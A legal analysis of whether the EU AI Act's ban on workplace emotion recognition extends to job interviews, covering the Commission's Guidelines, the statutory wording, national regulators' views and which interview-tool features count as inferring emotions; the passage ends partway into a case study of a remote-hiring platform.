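# Whether the EU AI Act's ban on workplace emotion recognition covers job interviews

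## What the ban says and what emotion-scoring interview tools do

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose and prohibits some practices altogether. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education ("the ban"). Some recruitment software does something similar to job candidates, who do not yet work for the employer. It uses a candidate's face, voice or movements in an interview to produce a rating such as "enthusiasm". The ban does not mention candidates, so it is unclear whether it protects them.

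The European Commission, the EU's executive, thinks the ban covers job interviews. In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), it interprets "workplace" to include candidates during selection and hiring. The Commission published the Guidelines as an approved draft on 4 February 2025 and adopted them in July 2025, according to BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). Even after adoption, they do not bind the courts. The Commission acknowledges in the Guidelines that only the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, can settle what the Act means for the whole Union. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the ban covers interviews.

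By early 2026, a year after the ban began to apply, no authority had announced any action under Article 5, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series of legal analyses from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

### The text and its conditions

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits "the placing on the market, the putting into service for this specific purpose", and also "the use", of AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" when this takes place "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". It exempts systems intended "for medical or safety reasons". The European Commission breaks the provision into four conditions, all of which must hold at once:

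1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system infers emotions.
3. This happens in the area of the workplace or of education and training institutions.
4. No medical or safety reason takes the system out of the ban.

For job interviews, the main disputes are whether a selection procedure is part of the "workplace" and whether a particular score counts as an inferred emotion. The ban's other conditions are easier to apply. The next two sections examine the two disputes in turn.

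The ban covers marketing, putting into service and use, so it applies to everyone who supplies or runs an interview tool. Article 3 of the Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. For interview tools, this is usually the software vendor. A deployer is whoever uses the system in a professional capacity, here the employer or the recruitment agency. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so an employer that builds its own tool and never sells it can still fall under the ban.

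In a footnote to the Guidelines, the Commission takes the view that a system meets the marketing condition if its technology is capable of inferring emotions. The Act's Recital 44 uses a narrower phrase, "intended to be used". (A recital is a numbered paragraph before the articles of an EU law that explains their purpose and guides interpretation but creates no rule.) A vendor that ships a system with its emotion module switched off would fall under the ban on the Commission's reading, but might not under the recital's wording. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its instalment on emotion recognition, finds it unclear whether the ban covers systems that read emotions only as a side function, such as a meeting transcriber that also infers how the speakers feel.

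The medical and safety exception would rarely cover a job interview. The European Commission reads it narrowly. Therapeutic use means a certified medical device, and safety means protecting life and health, which excludes detecting theft or fraud. The exception doesn't cover general stress monitoring either. An employer that wanted to score stress in applicants for crane operator jobs, on the grounds that it saves lives, would have to show that the score is strictly necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work. A trial on a simulator is an obvious alternative.

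The Act also defines an "emotion recognition system" as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. The Guidelines misquote this as "identifying and inferring" instead of "identifying or inferring". The ban does not use the defined term or the words "biometric data"; it refers only to systems that infer emotions. The Commission still interprets the ban as limited to systems that infer emotions from biometric data, to keep it consistent with the Act's other rules on emotion recognition, and the Future of Privacy Forum accepts that limit.

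Article 3 of the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data resulting from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Measurements of a face, voice or typing rhythm can all qualify. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has a similar definition but also requires that the data allow or confirm the person's unique identification. The Commission notes that the AI Act lacks this requirement and treats the Act's definition as broader. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14, the concept should be interpreted "in the light of" the GDPR. If the GDPR's definition applied, the ban would not cover systems that cannot identify anyone.

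Requiring biometric data to identify someone would remove most of the ban's effect on interview tools, because a count of how often a candidate smiled doesn't identify the candidate. The Commission's reading seems stronger. The legislature left the identification requirement out and defined "biometric identification" separately in the next point of the same article, which would make little sense if all biometric data already had to identify someone. The question remains open until a court decides it.

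The Act classes emotion recognition systems that fall outside the ban as high-risk. Providers may market them and deployers may use them, but both must meet strict duties. Annex III of the Act lists most high-risk systems, including recruitment software. The disputed question of whether the ban covers job candidates therefore determines whether an emotion-scoring interview tool is illegal or only heavily regulated.

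EURES's *Jobseekers know your rights in the age of AI hiring* (2026), an article on the EU's job portal, tells applicants they have a right not to have AI analyse their facial expressions, tone of voice or body language in an interview. The ban is narrower because it covers only AI that infers emotions. According to the portal's disclaimer, its articles do not necessarily reflect the Commission's view.

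### From a recording to a ranking

Recruitment is among the most frequently cited uses of emotion monitoring at work, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a post on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog. The products used for this analyse signals such as small facial movements, speech patterns, tone of voice and posture. They turn interviews into rankings in broadly the same way.

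An emotion-scoring interview tool first records video and audio of the candidate, who either answers set questions on a webcam, often with no interviewer present, or talks to a recruiter on a video call.

The software then turns the recording into measurements. It finds the face in each frame, marks points such as the corners of the mouth and the inner ends of the eyebrows, and uses their positions to calculate how far each part of the face has moved. It also measures head tilt, gaze and posture from the picture, and pitch, loudness, speaking speed and the length of pauses from the sound. A two-minute answer recorded at 25 frames a second gives 3,000 frames to measure. By this stage at the latest, the vendor or employer is processing biometric data. Newer systems may skip the hand-picked measurements and feed picture and sound straight into a neural network, which learns its own.

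These numbers go to a model that has learned from labelled examples. The developers collect many clips and label each with an emotion word, which is either the emotion an actor was asked to perform or the word raters chose after watching the clip. Training adjusts the model until its output for each clip comes close to the label, so the model learns which measurements go with which labels. The label may not match what the person in the clip felt, and the developers often have no way of checking.

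According to the European Commission, a system "identifies" an emotion when it compares a face or voice with a pattern programmed into it beforehand, and "infers" one when it deduces the emotion by its own analysis, including by machine learning, as a trained model does. On the Commission's reading, the ban covers older pattern-matching tools as well as trained models, because Recital 44 mentions both identifying and inferring.

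For a new candidate, the model produces a score for each label in each stretch of the recording, and the software averages these scores over an answer or the whole interview. Suppose the average for "enthusiasm" is 0.62 for one candidate and 0.55 for another. The recruiter sees 62 and 55, perhaps combined with marks for the content of the answers, and a list that ranks the first candidate above the second. The screen may not show that the difference came from eyebrows and vocal pitch, or that a different camera angle might have eliminated it.

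### The reasons for the ban and the evidence behind them

Recital 44 cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because the expression of emotion varies across cultures and situations, and even within one individual. The shortcomings it names are limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. It also says that, given the "imbalance of power in the context of work or education" and the intrusiveness of these systems, they could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

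The list of shortcomings closely matches the wording of a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four co-authors. The European Commission cites the review in the Guidelines, by way of a post from the American Civil Liberties Union, as a reason to doubt emotion recognition. Barrett and her co-authors examined more than a thousand published studies of how people's faces express anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They asked whether people in a given emotional state reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the state, and whether the pattern holds across groups and situations. People made the expected faces more often than chance would predict. But they scowled only about 30 per cent of the time when angry, and they also scowled when not angry, for instance when concentrating.

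In an interview, a program that detected scowls perfectly but relied only on them would therefore miss about seven in ten moments of anger. It would also wrongly flag candidates as angry when they scowled while thinking hard about a question. A better camera would not fix these errors, because they come from the weak link between facial expressions and emotions.

The review is old, though, and covers only faces. A current model that combines face, voice and wording has more to go on, so the 30 per cent should not be read as its success rate or its error rate. Vendors' accuracy figures also need care. If a vendor tests its model against raters' labels, a high figure means that the model agrees with the raters, who were themselves guessing from the clip.

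The ban's four conditions do not include accuracy, so a tool whose "stress" score was always right would still be inferring emotions. Perfect accuracy would, if anything, increase the concern about power, because a candidate who needs the job can hardly refuse the interview and could no longer hide their nerves. Evidence on reliability becomes relevant in borderline cases, where a court has to choose between two readings of a word and looks to the purpose of the ban.

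### How the ban came into the Act

The Commission's April 2021 draft of the Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, did not prohibit employers from scoring emotions. It contained transparency rules for emotion recognition and, as Wolters Kluwer recounts, listed such systems as high-risk only for law enforcement and for migration, asylum and border control.

Objections came within two months. On 18 June 2021 the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's two data protection bodies, issued Joint Opinion 5/2021. They called using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable", as quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, and wanted it prohibited except in well-specified health or research cases. European Digital Rights, a network of civil society groups, published a statement that November. Wolters Kluwer cites it as part of the same campaign for a general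 prohibition extending beyond workplaces and schools.

According to the chronology at European Sources Online, the Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. Parliament's amendments introduced the workplace ban. Amendment 226 added it to Article 5, and amendment 52 added a matching passage to a recital. Negotiators for the two institutions reached an informal deal in December 2023. Parliament endorsed the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

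The data protection bodies had asked for a ban that applied everywhere and suggested an exception for health or research. The final ban applies in only two settings, with an exception for medical or safety reasons. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2025.

In July 2026 the legislature amended the Act. The amending regulation, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, adds prohibitions to Article 5 on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. It leaves point (f) unchanged, so a court would still be interpreting the 2024 wording. The amendment came some seventeen months after the Commission had published its view on candidates, but the legislature neither confirmed nor corrected that view. Little follows from this, since the new prohibitions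 address quite different problems.

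## Whether "workplace" includes job candidates

The European Commission makes its case for covering candidates in one sentence, in paragraph 254 of the Guidelines. It first defines "workplace" broadly as any physical or virtual space where people carry out tasks assigned by an employer or another organisation they belong to. Offices, warehouses, shops, museums, cars and temporary sites all count, whether the person is an employee, a contractor, a trainee or a volunteer. The Commission then adds that the notion should "also" apply to candidates during selection and hiring.

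It gives three reasons. The ban should be consistent with the Act's other employment provisions, which already extend to recruitment. Employers and candidates have unequal power. And the intrusion that emotion recognition involves "may already apply at the recruitment stage". According to two of the examples that follow, employers may not use emotion recognition during recruitment or during a probationary period. Under paragraph 255, the ban also protects people applying to a school or university, so an institution may not use emotion recognition on them during admission tests.

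These numbers come from the February 2025 text. Legal documents citing the passage should use the paragraph number and wording from the version adopted that July.

A candidate falls outside the Commission's own description of a workplace, because nobody has assigned them any work yet. The case for including candidates therefore depends on the three reasons. Intrusiveness is the weaker reason compared with unequal power, because emotion recognition is just as intrusive when a shop uses it on customers, which the ban doesn't cover. Recital 44 gives unequal power as a ground for the ban. But a migrant facing a border official has less power than most job candidates, and the ban doesn't cover that interview either. Power and intrusiveness can help a court choose between two possible meanings of "workplace", but they can't extend the word to every setting where someone is vulnerable, so much depends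 on what the text allows.

### What the wording allows

The English text bans inferring emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". If the legislature had meant only a physical place, "in the workplace" would have been enough. "Areas of" suggests a field of life, and the Act uses "areas" that way in Annex III, which sorts high-risk systems into eight areas, including employment. Hiring belongs to the field of work even if the candidate never enters the employer's building.

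Recital 44 also supports the Commission's wider reading. It refers to detecting emotions in "situations related to the workplace", and a job interview is plainly such a situation. But the Court of Justice has long held that a recital cannot justify a reading that contradicts the article itself, so Recital 44 helps the Commission only if "workplace" can have that wider meaning.

Other language versions of the Act weaken the argument from "areas of". The EU publishes its laws in 24 languages, and every version is equally authentic. The German text says "am Arbeitsplatz" (at the workplace) and the Danish says "på arbejdspladser" (at workplaces). Neither has an equivalent of "areas of".

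When language versions differ, the Court of Justice looks at the purpose of the rule and the structure of the law around it rather than choosing one version over the rest. The difference in wording therefore can't settle the matter, whether the Commission cites the extra words in English or a vendor cites their absence in German and Danish.

### The case against covering candidates

The simplest objection to including job candidates is that they do not work for the employer yet. In ordinary speech, a workplace is where someone works, and a candidate interviewing by webcam from home is not at one.

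Suppose an employer uses the same emotion-scoring tool on three applicants for the same post. Anna interviews in front of a camera at the employer's office. Ben interviews from home. Carla already works for the company and is applying for a promotion.

If "workplace" means a place, the ban protects Anna and probably not Ben, although the software does the same thing to both. If it covers only people who already work for the employer, the ban protects only Carla. But the article protects "a natural person" and doesn't mention workers or employees, so this reading adds a condition that the legislature did not write. Neither result has much to do with the imbalance of power that the ban is meant to address. Treating recruitment as part of the workplace gives all three the same protection. The Commission doesn't make this argument in paragraph 254, but it is probably the best one available, because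 it works as well in German and Danish as in English.

The Commission's other examples also show that location alone doesn't decide whether the ban applies. A supermarket may use cameras to look for suspicious customers, with safeguards, but may not track the emotions of its staff, even though both groups are in the same shop. The difference is their relationship to the business, and a candidate's relationship to an employer is closer to an employee's than to a shopper's.

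A more technical objection starts from Annex III. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* summarises point 4(a) as covering AI systems for recruitment and selection. The legislature mentioned recruitment there but not in Article 5, so the omission looks deliberate. On this view, the Commission's argument from consistency supports the opposite conclusion, because the Act deals with hiring under the high-risk rules and leaves it out of the ban.

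But point 4 also names promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance monitoring, none of which Article 5 mentions. If that omission excluded them from the ban, an employer could score its staff's emotions to decide whom to promote, and very little of the ban would be left. The two provisions are structured differently, with Annex III listing individual uses under a heading and Article 5 covering a whole field with one phrase. A tool also isn't lawful just because it is on the high-risk list. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that using a high-risk system can still be a prohibited practice if it meets all the conditions of a ban.

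The objection still has some force. Point 4 is headed "employment, workers' management and access to self-employment", while Article 5 uses the narrower word "workplace". Lawyers usually assume that a legislature means different things when it uses different words, and the Commission does not explain the difference.

The last objection is that people must be able to tell from the law what it punishes, as Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires. Breaching the ban can lead to heavy fines, yet someone could reasonably conclude that "workplace" doesn't include applicants. The principle can also apply to administrative fines if they are criminal in nature. Elsewhere in the Guidelines, the European Commission sets out the tests for this: how national law classifies the penalty, what kind of offence it punishes and how severe it is. Fines as large as the Act's would probably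 count as criminal.

Under the Court of Justice's case law, however, a rule can be foreseeable even if a company needs a lawyer to understand it, especially when the company is acting in its own line of business. For almost all the time that the ban has applied, any lawyer advising a vendor of interview software could have found the Commission's view. But a non-binding document cannot make an unclear law clear. If it could, the Commission would in effect be writing the offence. A court could address this problem by holding that the ban covers candidates and ordering the employer to stop using the tool, while still reducing or cancelling the fine of a company that had relied in good faith on the narrower reading.

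None of these objections seems strong enough to defeat the Commission's reading, though the Act's use of "workplace" rather than "employment" does count against it. A court that interprets the ban according to its purpose would more likely than not apply it to candidates.

### Authorities and commentators

The Danish text of the Act lacks the words "areas of", but Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, reached the same result as the Commission. Its October 2025 guidance, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der udleder følelser på arbejdspladser og uddannelsesinstitutioner*, finds that the wording limits the ban only by place. The article does not specify which people at a workplace it protects.

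Digitaliseringsstyrelsen then reads a second limit into the ban and acknowledges that this goes beyond the wording. Because Recital 44 justifies the ban by unequal power, the agency concludes that the ban protects only people on the weaker side of an unequal relationship. This includes job candidates but excludes customers and guests, even when they are on the premises. The agency lists recruitment situations, including job interviews and tests, as part of the "workplace". Its example is a system that analyses a candidate's face or voice during an interview to judge their honesty or stress level.

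The Danish agency's rule of thumb for identifying a workplace fits candidates poorly. The test is whether one party is subordinate to the other, typically because an employer assigns the person tasks, but a candidate takes no orders from the employer and can end the interview at any time. The agency replies that the imbalance of power already exists at that stage, which repeats the Commission's second reason. The Danish guidance therefore shows that an authority can interpret the ban as covering candidates without relying on the words "areas of", but it adds little independent support for that interpretation.

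According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Dutch data protection authority also reads the ban as covering recruitment and selection, along with working from home, distance learning and applications for education. The authority had invited public comments on the ban in 2024, before the Guidelines appeared.

Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, is less explicit. It bases its overview on the Guidelines, but its examples are call centre employees and the monitoring of students and teachers, and it doesn't mention candidates. The overview is short, so the omission is probably not significant, and a vendor would be unwise to treat it as permission.

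Marassi, writing on Wolters Kluwer's legal blog in March 2025, sees "limited room for debate" on the workplace condition and takes the ban to apply from recruitment to dismissal. Her doubts concern other parts of the ban, such as the meaning of "emotion". A few weeks earlier, the law firm Lewis Silkin had advised businesses in *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025) that the ban covers candidates and staff on probation. Both rely on the Guidelines on this point, so they are better evidence of how lawyers have received the Commission's view than of whether it is right.

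The Future of Privacy Forum is more cautious. It accepts that Recital 44 widens the ban, but finds that "related to the workplace" leaves room for interpretation and may need case-by-case analysis. It suggests that clearer guidelines might be necessary for legal certainty. An interview easily fits that phrase, but it is much harder to say whether the phrase covers a recruiter who runs emotion recognition software on a video posted online by someone who hasn't applied for a job.

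### The weight of the Guidelines and the route to the Court of Justice

While the Guidelines were still a draft, Marassi wrote on Wolters Kluwer's blog that they would apply only once formally adopted. Adoption made them the Commission's official position, but not law. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, they have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July 2025.

The European Commission describes the Guidelines as practical help for the authorities that enforce the Act and the companies that must comply with it. It promises to review them regularly and warns that Article 5 always requires a case-by-case assessment, so the Guidelines' examples are "merely indicative". That warning also applies to their unqualified statement about recruitment.

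Most national authorities will probably follow the Guidelines, because that is the easiest way to stay in line with the other member states. Denmark's Digitaliseringsstyrelsen wrote its main guidance on the prohibitions, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, partly to supplement them. But an authority can fine a vendor only for breaching Article 5 itself, not for breaching paragraph 254 of the Guidelines. A national court may adopt the Commission's reasoning, or reject it and read "workplace" more narrowly.

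A vendor would have little success challenging paragraph 254 directly, because the EU courts can generally annul only acts that have binding legal effects. The question would more probably come up in a national dispute. For example, an authority might order an employer to switch off an emotion-scoring interview tool, or fine the vendor, and the company could challenge the decision in court. A rejected candidate could also sue the employer under national law, arguing that the interview was illegal.

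The national court can then pause the case and ask the Court of Justice whether the ban covers candidates. A court whose decisions cannot be appealed generally must ask, unless the answer is obvious or the Court of Justice has already given it. An enforcement authority cannot ask, because only courts and tribunals can. The Court of Justice interprets the article, and the national court then decides the case. The referral usually takes well over a year.

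A ruling by the Court of Justice would bind courts across the Union and would normally apply from the day the ban took effect. If the Court agreed with the Commission that the ban covers job candidates, employers that had used emotion recognition in interviews since that day would have broken the law.

Such a ruling is unlikely soon because enforcement has barely begun. Penalties have been available since August 2025, but the European Commission's first yearly review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for their enforcement rules. When the review appeared in May 2026, member states were still designating their authorities.

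The Commission could have clarified the position of job candidates in its review, but it did not mention them. The review repeats the article's phrase about the areas of workplace and education institutions without explaining it. Most of the member states that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of prohibitions, citing a lack of practical experience. The Commission also heard from 547 companies, organisations and individuals, and many of their suggestions on biometrics concerned a broader ban on emotion recognition, for instance in migration. The Commission saw no immediate need for a broader ban because it had no evidence that the high-risk rules were too weak, but it marked the subject for further consideration.

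This is weak evidence for either side, because the review was meant to find practices that the prohibitions miss, and the Commission already thinks they cover recruitment. The Commission's answer on migration does confirm that unequal power alone does not bring a situation under the ban.

### The interviewer on the same call

A court might be able to resolve a case without deciding whether "workplace" includes candidates. If a recruiter interviews a candidate by video and the software scores every face and voice on the call, it also infers the emotions of the recruiter, who is an employee at work even on the narrowest reading of "workplace".

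The vendor would reply that the recruiter's scores are a by-product. Paragraph 270 of the Guidelines gives this reply some support. There, the European Commission says the ban does not cover systems that look for aggressive behaviour in a football stadium and inevitably pick up the security staff as well, because assessing employees is not the systems' main objective. The operator must still put safeguards in place to avoid screening employees and make sure the system does not harm them.

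The comparison with a stadium is weak, though. A camera pointed at a crowd can't avoid filming the guards, whereas video-call software usually receives each participant's picture and sound separately and could ignore the recruiter's. If an employer could have excluded its own staff with a setting, their inclusion was hardly unavoidable. A closer example is the Commission's view that the ban covers systems that monitor a team's emotional tone through voice and images from hybrid video calls. An interview in a meeting room with a single microphone is more like the stadium, because the software has to separate the two voices before it can leave one out.

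Some employers may want the recruiter's emotion scores, perhaps to teach interviewers to seem warmer. The Commission would allow a comparable use in call centres if it serves only the employee's own training, the results are never shared with anyone who makes personnel decisions, and they don't affect the working relationship. The ban applies once a manager uses the scores to decide which recruiters to keep.

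A vendor can avoid analysing the interviewer, who is an employee, by processing only the candidate's side of the call. In a recorded interview where the candidate answers set questions alone, there is no employee to protect. In a dispute about either kind of tool, the court would have to decide whether the ban covers the candidate.

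## Which features of an interview tool count as inferring emotions

Assuming that the ban protects job candidates, the legality of an interview tool depends on what each of its features does. A single product may transcribe the answers, score their content and rate the candidate's face. The employer may be able to keep the transcript but have to drop the face rating. Under the Guidelines, three questions decide whether the ban covers a feature:

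1. Does it use biometric data?
2. Does it draw a conclusion about an emotion?
3. Does a medical or safety reason apply?

The ban covers a feature if it infers emotions from biometric data and isn't used for medical or safety reasons. Warning candidates in advance doesn't lift the ban, because telling people about emotion recognition does not in itself make it lawful, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

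### Biometric data and text

The European Commission counts a wide range of measurements as biometric, including gestures, gait, eye movements, heartbeat and brain activity as well as the face and voice. In its examples, the ban covers software that infers emotions from how a person types, but not software that infers them from what the person wrote. When a candidate types an answer in an online test, the employer may therefore analyse the words for emotions but not the keystrokes.

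Software has to process the voice to transcribe a spoken interview. If the scoring model then receives only the words, the score is based on text. But some transcripts also record pauses and hesitations, which are part of how someone speaks. A "nervousness" score based on the length of pauses would probably use biometric data, even if the pauses are recorded in a text file.

Systems that take in sound directly are harder to check, because a vendor may say that they score only content. A buyer could test this claim by having an actor give the same answer word for word, once flatly and once with energy. If the "enthusiasm" score changes, the system is using the voice.

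The article doesn't mention biometric data, so a court that read it literally could extend the ban to emotion scores drawn from transcripts. The Commission's reading will probably hold, though, because Recital 44 attributes the danger to systems that infer emotions from biometric data.

If the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, an employer can get much the same judgement from text. Horiuchi (2026), in *Governing Mental-State Inference*, imagines an employer who receives a score classifying an applicant as emotionally unstable. In one version, the score comes from brain signals recorded by a wearable device. In the other, software derives it from the applicant's writing and old online posts. The accuracy, the recipient and the hiring decision are the same in both. Yet on the Commission's reading, Horiuchi notes, the Act can treat such judgements differently depending on whether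 they come from biometric data or language. The paper calls this gap "functional, not absolute", since other parts of the Act may still regulate the text version.

Emotional instability is a lasting trait, so even detecting it from brain signals may not count as inferring an emotion. Boredom is a clearer example. The ban covers a tool that detects boredom in a candidate's voice, but not a language model that detects it in the transcript.

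One defence of this distinction is that people control their words better than their faces. Reliability is a weaker defence. Horiuchi cites a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated personality traits from Facebook posts. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's descriptions of themselves, which corresponds to about 8 per cent of the variation. Those models are old and the study didn't test emotions, but it gives no reason to assume that text is a reliable source. Horiuchi would base the rules on the judgement made about a person rather than its source, so both versions of the instability score would face the same strict duties.

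### Emotions and visible expressions

Recital 18 of the Act lists eleven emotions, including happiness, anger, embarrassment, excitement and satisfaction. The list is not exhaustive, and the European Commission wants the concept read broadly. Enthusiasm isn't on the list but is close to excitement, so scoring it is risky. An "engagement" score taken from a candidate's face is also risky, because the Commission says that a school may not use emotion recognition to infer its students' interest and attention. The ban also applies if a system concludes from biometric data that someone is showing an angry attitude, so a vendor can't avoid it by calling the result an attitude.

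A tool that detects a smile is recognizing emotion only if it also infers an emotion from the smile, such as happiness. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but an employer may not use AI to conclude from a frown or a missing smile that an employee is unhappy with customers.

EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) predicts that companies will exploit this distinction as a loophole. EPIC, a privacy research centre in Washington, submitted the comments seven weeks before the Guidelines appeared. Its example is Retorio, a company that sells AI coaching for customer service staff. Retorio said that the Act didn't apply to its product because the AI was only "checking facial expressions". But the product also suggested to employees what emotions other people might see in their expressions, which EPIC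 considered effectively the same as emotion recognition. EPIC wanted the ban to cover any system that has the effect of inferring emotions.

The Guidelines partly address this concern, because they treat an expression as covered once a system uses it to infer an emotion. They don't deal with claims about how a person appears to others. An interview vendor could report that a candidate "comes across as enthusiastic" and insist that it isn't describing the candidate's feelings.

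A court should probably reject that defence. Many emotion scores only predict how viewers would label a clip, and almost any vendor could escape the ban if careful wording were enough.

A bare count of smiles is harder to classify, because the recruiter decides what it means, and the ban doesn't cover conclusions that people draw for themselves. But if the vendor states in its manual that more than eight smiles a minute indicate enthusiasm, or the software converts the count into a "positivity" score, the vendor is supplying a system for inferring emotions.

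### Physical states and stress

Recital 18 excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so software that detects that a pilot is tired does not infer an emotion. A camera-based test of pilot candidates' eyesight and reaction speed does not infer one either. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list that test as a high-risk recruitment tool. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

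Software can't always separate physical states from emotions. A "low energy" rating could mean that a candidate is tired or bored. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that pain and fatigue produce expressions that look like emotions, and that it is unclear whether the ban covers moods. The Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. It says that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, but also that the ban covers systems for detecting burnout or depression at work.

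Stress has a physical side, such as a faster heartbeat, and an emotional side, such as anxiety. Wolters Kluwer's blog describes products that track workers' stress from physiological data, and vendors could argue that these products measure only the physical side.

The European Commission doesn't seem to accept that argument. It refused to exempt general stress monitoring, which would make little sense if stress were outside the ban. It also says that employers may not normally use AI devices to measure anxiety from stress levels. A tool that labels a candidate "nervous" because their pulse is 110 has gone beyond measurement and drawn a conclusion about how the candidate feels. Vendors should assume that the ban covers stress scores.

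### Intentions, honesty and personality

The Commission refers to "emotions or intentions" when it explains the ban, but the article itself mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore doubts that the ban covers software that detects intentions, for example by using facial expressions on video calls to tell whether an employee plans to resign. It reports that the Dutch data protection authority interprets the ban as covering intentions too.

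The Future of Privacy Forum also says, incorrectly, that Recital 44 doesn't mention intentions. The recital mentions them when it describes the danger, but refers only to systems that detect a person's "emotional state" when it sets out what to prohibit. The Forum still has the better argument, because the legislature included intentions in the definition of emotion recognition systems but not in the ban, and a court may hesitate to add them to a provision that carries heavy fines. If the ban leaves intentions out, it wouldn't cover a tool that predicts from a candidate's face whether they will accept an offer, unless the tool infers an emotion to make that prediction.

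Lying is closer to an intention than to an emotion, but software that scores honesty from the voice may do so by first inferring nervousness, which is an emotion. The European Commission mentions lie detectors among the uses of emotion recognition technology, and the Danish guidance lists honesty scoring in interviews as an example of what the ban covers. A court would probably agree if the vendor's system relied on signs of anxiety.

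Whether personality scores count as inferring emotions is less certain. Conscientiousness is a lasting disposition, unlike the passing emotions in Recital 18, and the Commission's explanation of the ban doesn't discuss personality scores. A system that rates cheerfulness in every answer and averages the ratings into an "extraversion" score does infer emotions. A model that predicts a trait directly from video may not, although "emotional stability" would be a borderline case even then. Employers usually can't see how a system produced a score, so they would have to ask the vendor.

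### Medical and safety reasons

The European Commission expects employers who rely on the medical and safety exception to have safeguards, such as a written expert opinion on the specific case, and says they may not use the data for any other purpose. An employer could measure the stress of someone working with dangerous chemicals if high stress posed a specific danger, but could not use the result to assess that person's performance. By the same logic, an employer could not add a safety measurement to a candidate's overall ranking.

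The Commission accepts emotion recognition that helps employees with autism or improves accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. This exception could also cover software that explains an interviewer's facial expressions to an autistic candidate, since it helps the candidate take part and doesn't rate anyone. The Commission doesn't explain whether such an aid would have to be a certified medical device, as therapeutic software must.

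### The test applied to common features

The results below are applications of the three questions, not official rulings. The last column gives the closest example from an authority.

| Feature | Result | Reason | Closest official example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasm scored from the face | Banned | It draws a conclusion about an emotion from biometric data | Emotion recognition during recruitment |
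| Stress scored from the voice | Banned | The Commission does not treat stress as merely physical | Stress scoring in a job interview, in the Danish guidance |
| Honesty scored from the voice | Unclear, probably banned | Honesty is not an emotion, but the software may judge it from nervousness | Honesty scoring in a job interview, in the Danish guidance |
| Count of smiles | Not banned | It records an expression, as long as the system does not link it to an emotion | Counting newsreaders' smiles |
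| Eye tracking to catch cheating | Not banned | It follows the candidate's gaze; detecting anxiety as well would bring it under the ban | Eye tracking in online exams |
| Scoring of a written transcript | Not banned | The Commission does not count text as biometric data | Sentiment analysis of an article |
| Personality scored from video | Unclear | A trait is not an emotion, but the system may infer emotions to reach it | None |
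| Practice app that a candidate uses alone | Not banned | The candidate uses it outside the hiring process | Language app used outside a school |
| General meeting tool with an unused emotion feature | Not banned for the employer; unclear for the vendor | The employer infers nothing, but the vendor sells a system that can | None |

The ban does not cover the practice app, even if it scores emotions from the face, because the candidate uses it privately, outside the hiring process. The European Commission allows emotion recognition in a language app used privately, but not in one that a school requires its students to use. An employer that made candidates use the practice app, or received their scores, would bring it into the hiring process. In its draft on high-risk systems, the Commission classes a smart watch that tracks its wearer's mood as high-risk, even if only the wearer sees the results.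 A practice app that scores emotions would probably be high-risk too.

If the meeting tool's unused emotion feature is switched off, the employer isn't using AI to infer emotions. If the feature runs in the background and nobody looks at the scores, the system is still inferring emotions, and the employer would have to argue that this was not the tool's main objective. As with scoring the recruiter on a video call, that argument is weak if the employer could have switched the feature off.

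The vendor's position is less certain because of the Commission's footnote on what a system is capable of. Taken literally, the footnote could prevent a vendor from selling businesses a tool that reads customers' emotions on sales calls, although the Commission says the ban doesn't cover such use. The narrower wording of Recital 44 avoids this problem. A vendor that advertises the feature for interviews would breach the ban under either wording.

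### A video interview with and without emotion analysis

In April 2025, the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge described a consultancy that wants to recruit for fully remote jobs. Its interview platform records each conversation, produces a transcript and supplies "insights" to decision-makers who couldn't attend because of the time difference. One feature evaluates candidates' facial expressions, tone of voice and other non-verbal cues to identify enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement. The consultancy hopes AI will reduce the bias of human interviewers.

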